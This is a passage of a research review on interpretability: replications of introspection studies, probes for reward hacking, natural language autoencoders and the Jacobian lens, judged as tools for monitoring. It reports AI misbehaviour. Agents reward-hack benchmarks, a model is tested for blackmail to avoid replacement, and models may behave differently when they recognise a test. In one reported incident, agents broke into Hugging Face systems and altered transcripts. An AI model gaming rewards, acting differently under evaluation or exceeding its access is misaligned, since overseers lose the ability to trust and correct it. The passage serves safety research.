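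| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Detects | 30 of 94 | 32% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Detects and names | 70 of 94 | 74% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | Either measure | 30 of 126 | 24% |
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Picks the right sentence | 2 of 32 | 6% |

Lindsey measured something different from Hahami and colleagues. Lindsey added the vector at the token where the model begins its answer, so the signal was already where it was needed. Hahami and colleagues added it to a sentence earlier in the prompt, so attention heads had to carry the signal to the end, and only heads after the injected layer could do so. Zou and colleagues found that one head in layer 17 of the same Llama model matters most for reporting the right position. That head could not pick up a signal injected after layer 17.

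This doesn't explain why accuracy had already collapsed by layer 11, but the strength of the injections may. Hahami and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1 before multiplying it by the strength, whereas Lindsey multiplied the original vector. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found that the original vectors grow about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41 of Gemma-3-27B. If they also grow with depth in Llama, a vector of fixed length would be a strong injection in the early layers and a weak one in the later layers.

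The layer that appears best also depends on how success is defined. Qwen3-235B most often detected injections at layer 30, but it most often both detected the injection and named the concept correctly at layer 70. Lederman and Mahowald excluded many replies near layer 70 because they were incoherent, so the second peak is less certain. In Gemma3-27B, detection also peaked in the middle layers, while the ability to name the concept when forced to guess kept rising towards the final layers. A score that requires both detection and correct naming will tend to peak later than detection alone.

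### The failed replication and other null results

One attempt to repeat Lindsey's experiment on Llama 3.1 405B had no successes in 400 injection trials at layer 84, and trials at layers 70, 90 and 100 also failed. In Lederman and Mahowald's tests, the same model detected injections at layer 30 in 31.7% of coherent replies. But the detection rate fell to 4.3% at layer 70, and at layer 80 the model detected and correctly named the concept only 0.7% of the time. At that rate, 400 trials would produce about three successes. The failed attempt also used only two concepts and a compressed copy of the model. Its failure is good evidence that Lindsey's two-thirds depth doesn't carry over to this model, but weak evidence that the model can't detect injections at all.

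Lederman and Mahowald's own results are uncertain at the layers with low detection rates. Llama never falsely reported an injection in the trials without one, but they ran only 50 of these, so its actual false-positive rate could still be nearly 6%, which is higher than its detection rate at layer 70.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports a broader null result across eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered residual-stream activations, attention heads or SAE features and asked the models whether anything had changed. Their answers separated real interventions from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. A model that Ferrara trained to report such changes was almost perfect on the same test, so the test could detect the ability.

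In the two models where Ferrara calibrated the strength of the interventions, a linear probe detected them with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. Detection at the altered layer is unsurprising, since Ferrara put the signal there, but the probe also worked on later layers, up to the last one before the answer. The information was therefore still decodable when the models failed to report it. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence separated real interventions from shams with an AUROC of 0.647.

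Zou and colleagues got positive results from models in the same size range, after choosing concepts, layers and injection strengths that worked well. The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Small models don't generally report changes to their activations, but some can locate certain injected concepts at suitable layers and strengths.

The prompt also affects how often models report an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detected 0.3% of injections by default and 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work. A model's failure to report an injection under one prompt is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the signal.

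### What the signal is about

A model that detects an injection may be responding to the concept, to the intervention or to anything unusual in its state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) compared injections with prompts that tell the model it is obsessed with a concept, which make its state unusual without anyone editing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B rarely reported an injection on ordinary trials and often did on injection trials, but they also reported one after the obsession prompts. When given "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell injections from manipulated prompts.

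Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect general anomaly detection, which they don't count as introspection in the strong sense. Zou and colleagues do count it, provided that the report depends on the internal change and isn't a direct translation of that change into words. They disagree partly about a definition, but the experiment does bear on what to call the signal. After an obsession prompt, the signal is wrong if it means "someone has altered my activations", but it may be right if it means "something is unusual".

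The signal also seems to contain little information about which concept the researcher injected. When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Its correct guesses came later in the reply than its wrong ones. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often for injections at middle and late layers. They infer that the model first detects an anomaly, and that the continuing injection then steers it towards the right word. If so, Lindsey's requirement that the model name the concept partly measures ordinary steering.

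### Which components carry it

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* goes further than the behavioural studies by intervening on parts of Gemma3-27B. With injections at layer 37, the model detected 39.0% of concepts. Replacing the layer-45 MLP's output with its average from runs without an injection lowered this to 24.2%, the largest drop for any layer. Copying that MLP's output from an injected run into a normal one raised detection significantly, which no other component's output did. The MLP therefore contributes to detection, but the detection rate without its signal was still about 60% of the original.

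The researchers then used transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP with a large dictionary of sparse features, and selected 200 "gate" features that push the answer towards "no". An injection tends to make these features less active, and restoring them to their normal values lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Restoring features chosen for promoting "no" should produce more "no" answers anyway, so this drop is weaker evidence than the result from earlier layers. Removing a large set of features in those layers that respond to the injected vectors roughly doubled the activity of the main gate feature. This supports the explanation that the injection activates many weak signals, which together switch off a default "no".

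Many gate features respond to text around negative answers in general, so the chain could also make "yes" more likely on unrelated questions. The factual control would directly test whether restoring or silencing the gates affects only reports of injections.

Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, appears to have created much of this mechanism. The version of Gemma without it reported detecting an injected concept about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model with saved copies from each stage of training, the ability to detect injected concepts first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies.

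Zou and colleagues found a different set of components for their location task. Replacing the outputs of one or two "router" heads with their values from a run without an injection clearly reduced the model's accuracy. Another 32 heads in the middle layers affected whether the model named a position at all. The researchers then copied in the outputs of these 32 heads from a run with an injection at one position, and the outputs of the router heads from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position from the router heads' run in 38–40% of trials and the position from the other run in 3–5%. All the copied activations came from real runs, so the result doesn't depend on a learned direction with an exaggerated effect.

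In Gemma3-27B, by contrast, no single attention head mattered much for detection. This is probably because the tasks differ. A model has to move information between tokens to report where an injection was, but not to report an injection that is present at the token where it answers.

### Real, localisable and layer-specific

The evidence supports a real but unreliable signal in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. "Real" here means that injecting a concept changes the model's report in a way that a simple bias toward answering yes doesn't explain. Qwen3-235B meets a similar standard at some layers, and the case for Llama 3.1 405B rests on fewer controls. In Llama-3.1-8B, the location tasks support a real signal, but the yes-or-no task does not. The most defensible description of the signal is that it indicates that something is unusual and, in the models that passed the location tests, where.

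Researchers have found evidence for a location only in the open models. A few attention heads carry much of the position signal in the three models that Zou and colleagues studied, and the layer-45 MLP carries part of the detection signal in Gemma3-27B. Neither study shows that these are the only components involved. Lindsey varied the injection layer in Claude but did not test which components produce the report.

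Depth affects the result in every model where researchers found an effect and compared layers, but the model detects the change in a different layer from the one where injection works best. In Gemma3-27B, injection works best at layer 37, while the most important MLP for detection is in layer 45. The claim that introspection peaks two thirds of the way through therefore describes where Lindsey's injections worked best in Opus 4.1, and it doesn't carry over to the other models or tasks.

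## Signals found in production models and used for monitoring

Developers now use internal signals to monitor training runs, investigate incidents and judge whether a safety test was realistic. These production models are far larger than GPT-2 or Pythia, and researchers know much less about how they work. The evidence for these signals therefore depends more on how well they predict behaviour than on any known mechanism.

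### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what its designers wanted, for example by exploiting a bug in the program that grades the answer. In September 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Models know when they’re reward hacking*, which describes probes for it. The researchers found a direction by taking the difference between the mean activations on two classes of simple synthetic code examples. The examples came with labels, so nobody had to judge real agents' conduct to find it.

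They then studied three large open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks for AI agents, and found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs. This broad category covers recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying a remembered solution despite instructions to solve the problem. A probe that responded only to signs of an evaluation could therefore agree with many of these labels.

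Goodfire reports that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models miss when they read an agent's written reasoning. The step from short synthetic examples to long agent runs is a demanding test, because the two have little surface wording in common. But benchmarks with so much hacking are a poor guide to how a monitor will perform where hacking is rare. Let π be the share of runs that contain hacking, t the share of those that a monitor flags, and f the share of honest runs that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are correct is

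πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of runs that contain hacking (t) and 5% of runs that don't (f). If half of all runs contain hacking, about 95% of its alarms are correct, but if only one run in a thousand does, fewer than 2% of them are. On a benchmark where 96% of runs contain hacking, a monitor that flagged every run would be right 96% of the time.

To check what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for the internet text that activates it most strongly. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about a machine-learning system that cheated by hiding information in an image. These passages are good evidence that the direction responds to the idea of gaming a measure, since they are unrelated to the synthetic code, but they are weaker evidence for the title's claim that models "know" when they are reward hacking.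 The model was only reading about cheating, so the direction may track the topic rather than the model's own behavior. A useful test would compare an agent that honestly reviews someone else's exploit with one that uses an exploit without mentioning it.

Top-activating text also can't show that the signal affects behaviour. Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, uses an intervention as well as a monitor. Qu's method, Representational Effective Theory, summarises the path of a model's activations as movement between a few learned states. Qu built the monitor on an early checkpoint of a coding model, without using any hacks that a model had produced. After reinforcement learning made hacking more common, the unchanged monitor still detected it in the later checkpoint. Steering with the same representation suppressed hacking while keeping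 successful honest answers.

The test on a later checkpoint matters for monitoring because training can shift activations enough to break a probe. Like other steering experiments, this one doesn't show that the model's own decision to hack passes through these states.

### Describing an activation in words

A probe can detect only the property its designer chose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic wanted a method that could bring up properties nobody had thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) describes a pair of language models, both built from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single activation h and writes a short description z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only z and tries to rebuild h. Training rewards the pair for small errors, and the usual score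 is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation and h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6–0.8.

This score does not require z to be true. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "dog" and "recipe" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation. The rebuilt activations and the FVE would stay the same, but descriptions that should mention recipes would mention dogs. The same holds for any rewording that the reconstructor can undo.

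The initial training ties the words to their usual meanings. Before reinforcement learning, both models are trained on Claude Opus 4.5's imagined summaries of what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. A penalty then discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far. In some early runs without this preparation, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

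Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor wasn't relying on peculiarities of wording. The descriptions could still be false, because these changes preserve the meaning of false statements too.

The descriptions contain false statements. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which the passage never mentioned. Claims were more often right when they described a text's general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but false claims related to the text helped more than unrelated false ones. The false mention of the Sillok,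 for instance, still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. During training, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while the FVE rose.

All these checks concern claims about the input text, which a reader can compare with the text itself. Claims about what the model was thinking cannot be checked this way. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test of the method, does not label even an implausible description false, because an activation might conceivably encode something unrelated to the text.

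### Whether Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test

Safety tests are less informative if the model recognises them and behaves better than it otherwise would. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested whether it would resort to blackmail in a scenario where an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair. In one transcript, the model declined and did not mention a test in writing, but the autoencoder's descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

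Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such descriptions could be trusted. They took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token and had another model judge whether the description indicated awareness of an evaluation. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions was judged positive. Two of the authors labelled 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

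They then varied how much each situation resembled a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Of 50 ordinary coding sessions, 2 (4%) counted as aware. They also steered the model with the difference between its activations on a prompt that said it was being tested and its activations on a matched prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards testing raised the measure and steering away lowered it. Finally, they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same in every case, although several of the differences were within noise.

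These experiments agree, which is good evidence that the descriptions track something about tests, but the individual numbers are less certain. With 2 positives in 50, the true rate in ordinary sessions could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so 5% is a weak threshold. Counting a transcript as aware after one positive description in 50 also magnifies small error rates. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail scenario, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long.

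In the steering experiment, the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the autoencoder reads. A change in the descriptions therefore shows that the autoencoder can read that vector, but not that the model held the belief before anyone steered it.

The signal may indicate a benchmark's format instead of awareness of testing, as with Devbunova's first probe. The descriptions that counted as aware included "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", which name well-known benchmarks. The realism edits don't separate format from awareness. One edit turned a chemistry question with lettered options into a casual message from someone who had just run the experiment, which removed the format along with the appearance of a test. The measure can also respond to topic, since the two positive coding sessions were conversations about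 designing evaluations.

Devbunova's design, which crosses purpose with format, would help here. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do limit their claim in another way, by treating the measure as useful for comparing conditions, not as an estimate of how strongly the model believes anything.

### The Jacobian lens

Another Anthropic method starts from the effect of an activation on the words that a model may later produce. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a grid of numbers that records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Here the input is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and the output is the stream after the last layer, at that position or a later one, t′. The lens averages this grid over positions and over 1,000 varied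 texts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

To read an activation h, the researcher replaces all the later layers with this one grid and applies the model's usual scoring step:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

W_U contains a vector for each token in the vocabulary, and "norm" is the usual rescaling. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the activation unchanged. Averaging over many texts is meant to separate a general tendency to output a word from the way one particular text uses it.

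Each word also gets a direction v at each layer, so researchers can intervene. To swap "spider" for "ant", they put the two directions in a matrix V, calculate the activation's coordinates along them, c = V⁺h, exchange the two coordinates to get c′, and set

h′ = h + V(c′ − c).

The swap leaves everything at right angles to both directions unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. "Spider" appears in the lens at intermediate layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the swap, the model answers 6.

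Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, as we would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has. This is evidence against the possibility that the swap works only because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8".

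Gurnee and colleagues also built a direction for each intermediate concept from average activations, without using the lens. They split each direction into a part that a few lens directions can reproduce and a remainder. The reproducible part held about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values, the remainder's effect fell to 6%.

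Another experiment shows that information can be decodable from a model without being used for the task at hand. The model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped its representation of "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of a question about the passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. "Spanish" was about equally readable with the lens in both tasks, but the swap affected only the first, so a monitor that detected the word could not have distinguished the two cases.

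### A band of layers that might belong to the lens

The title refers to global workspace theory, the idea that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the lens directions play a similar role in Claude, but only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Within that band, the same concept tends to persist from one token to the next. The words in the lens are mostly noise in earlier layers and mostly the next word of the output in later ones. The team sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, so the boundaries are accurate only to about four percentage points.

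All these measurements use the lens, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of signal in early layers could be a fault of the lens. In an experiment that avoids this problem, they replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries, (1 − α)e_B + αe_A, and measured where each later activation fell on the line between the two pure cases. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly as α increased. From about layer 38 on their scale, it stayed near one country and then jumped to the other.

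This is independent evidence that processing changes at that depth, but it doesn't show that earlier layers lack content the model could report. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) later found, in *Circuits Updates*, that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the lens's average. Their improved version discards most of these gradients and includes a correction that other researchers had developed for early layers, and it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Claims about where the band begins should therefore be retested with the newer lens.

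The choice of layer also matters for natural language autoencoders, because a monitor at a single layer can miss a signal that another layer would reveal. Anthropic trained a model to exploit the known biases of its reward model, the system that scores replies during training. An autoencoder just before the midpoint of the trained model's layers produced descriptions that referred to these explicitly as reward model biases. An autoencoder at two thirds of the depth mentioned individual biases but not the concept of reward model bias.

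### The invited reviews

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the workspace paper, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they call the finding a landmark but object that their theory predicts "ignition", where information enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all. They proposed testing for ignition by presenting stimuli at graded strengths. Anthropic added evidence from ambiguous inputs after the two neuroscientists wrote their first draft, but they still consider the comparison with the brain incomplete.

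*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) assesses the lens as a method. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, accepts that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives some access to it. His team tried to repeat the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Several language tasks replicated, but the layer bands were less clean, and the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because of errors or a weaker model. On questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate result. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but this last result leaves the evidence for stored intermediate steps much weaker in Qwen than in Claude.

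Nanda also questions a result on test awareness from Gurnee and colleagues, who report that removing lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" can bring out harmful behaviour that a model otherwise doesn't show. Nanda points out that removing a word's direction also makes the model less likely to write the word, and that what a model writes in its reasoning affects what it does next. A useful control would block the same words in the output but leave the activations alone. If behaviour changed just as much, the original result would be little evidence of a silent belief. Nanda still expects some real effect, and would consider unspoken test awareness moderately more likely if the lens showed signs of it.

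### How much evidence a monitor needs

Nanda thinks the lens is better for generating hypotheses than for validating them, but still wants to use it on Google's models. This fits the approach the DeepMind team announced in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly, using empirical feedback to measure progress. By that standard, a probe that reliably detects reward hacking is worth using even if nobody knows how the model computes the signal.

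Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully, but now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to how models reach their answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is the growing need to investigate incidents.

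The main objection to relying on a signal without knowing its mechanism is that the monitor must then be justified by validation, and nobody may be able to label the most important cases. An engineer can often tell whether an agent exploited a bug by reading its code, but no comparable record shows whether a model silently believed it was in a test. Joshi and colleagues' warning applies here because a monitor that passes every available test may rely on a correlate that disappears in the cases it was built for.

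Researchers can partly make up for a lack of labels by training a behaviour into a model, because they then know the right answer. Anthropic gave automated auditors the model with the hidden objective, and those with a natural language autoencoder could identify the cause of its behaviour without seeing its training data. But Nanda suspects that such training distorts a model's internals and makes the planted objective unusually easy to find.

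The objection is strongest against claims about hidden states and weakest where someone can later check what happened. Claims still need validation when a mechanism is known, because the known mechanisms in large models are partial. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes a stricter form of the practical approach, in which researchers first turn a question about a model into a testable criterion and then collect data that meet it. This is fairly easy for "Is it reward hacking on this input?" and much harder for "Does the model have an objective it wouldn't admit to?"

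### Detecting, explaining and attributing a belief

Suppose an agent cheats on a coding task while an internal signal is high. A developer might draw any of the conclusions below, and each needs its own evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects cheating | Detection and false-alarm rates on new tasks and later versions of the model, with cheating about as common as in real use | Text that activates the signal strongly, or successful steering |
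| The signal helps explain this episode | A rerun in which changing the signal changes the conduct and matched changes don't, or independent evidence of the cause | An alarm during the episode |
| The agent believed it was in a test | A signal that follows the belief when format and topic point the other way, and affects conduct as the belief predicts | A description that mentions a test |

In July 2026, AI agents running a security benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI reported that its current monitor of written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, had it been running. That alarm would have been useful without any theory of the agents' motives, but explaining the incident was harder. Outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts,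 some of which the agents had altered, and couldn't query the main model involved, so they couldn't change an internal signal and see whether the agents would have acted differently.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Natural language autoencoders suggested that, well before it switched languages, the model had taken the user for a native speaker of the language it switched to. Anthropic researchers then searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. These faulty examples supported the hypothesis independently of the autoencoders' descriptions.

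Attributing a belief to a model requires more evidence, because a belief can be wrong. If Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test, the same signal should sometimes appear when a real user's request resembles a test, and the model should then behave as it does in tests. Changing the signal should also affect the model's behavior, even when its written reasoning stays the same.
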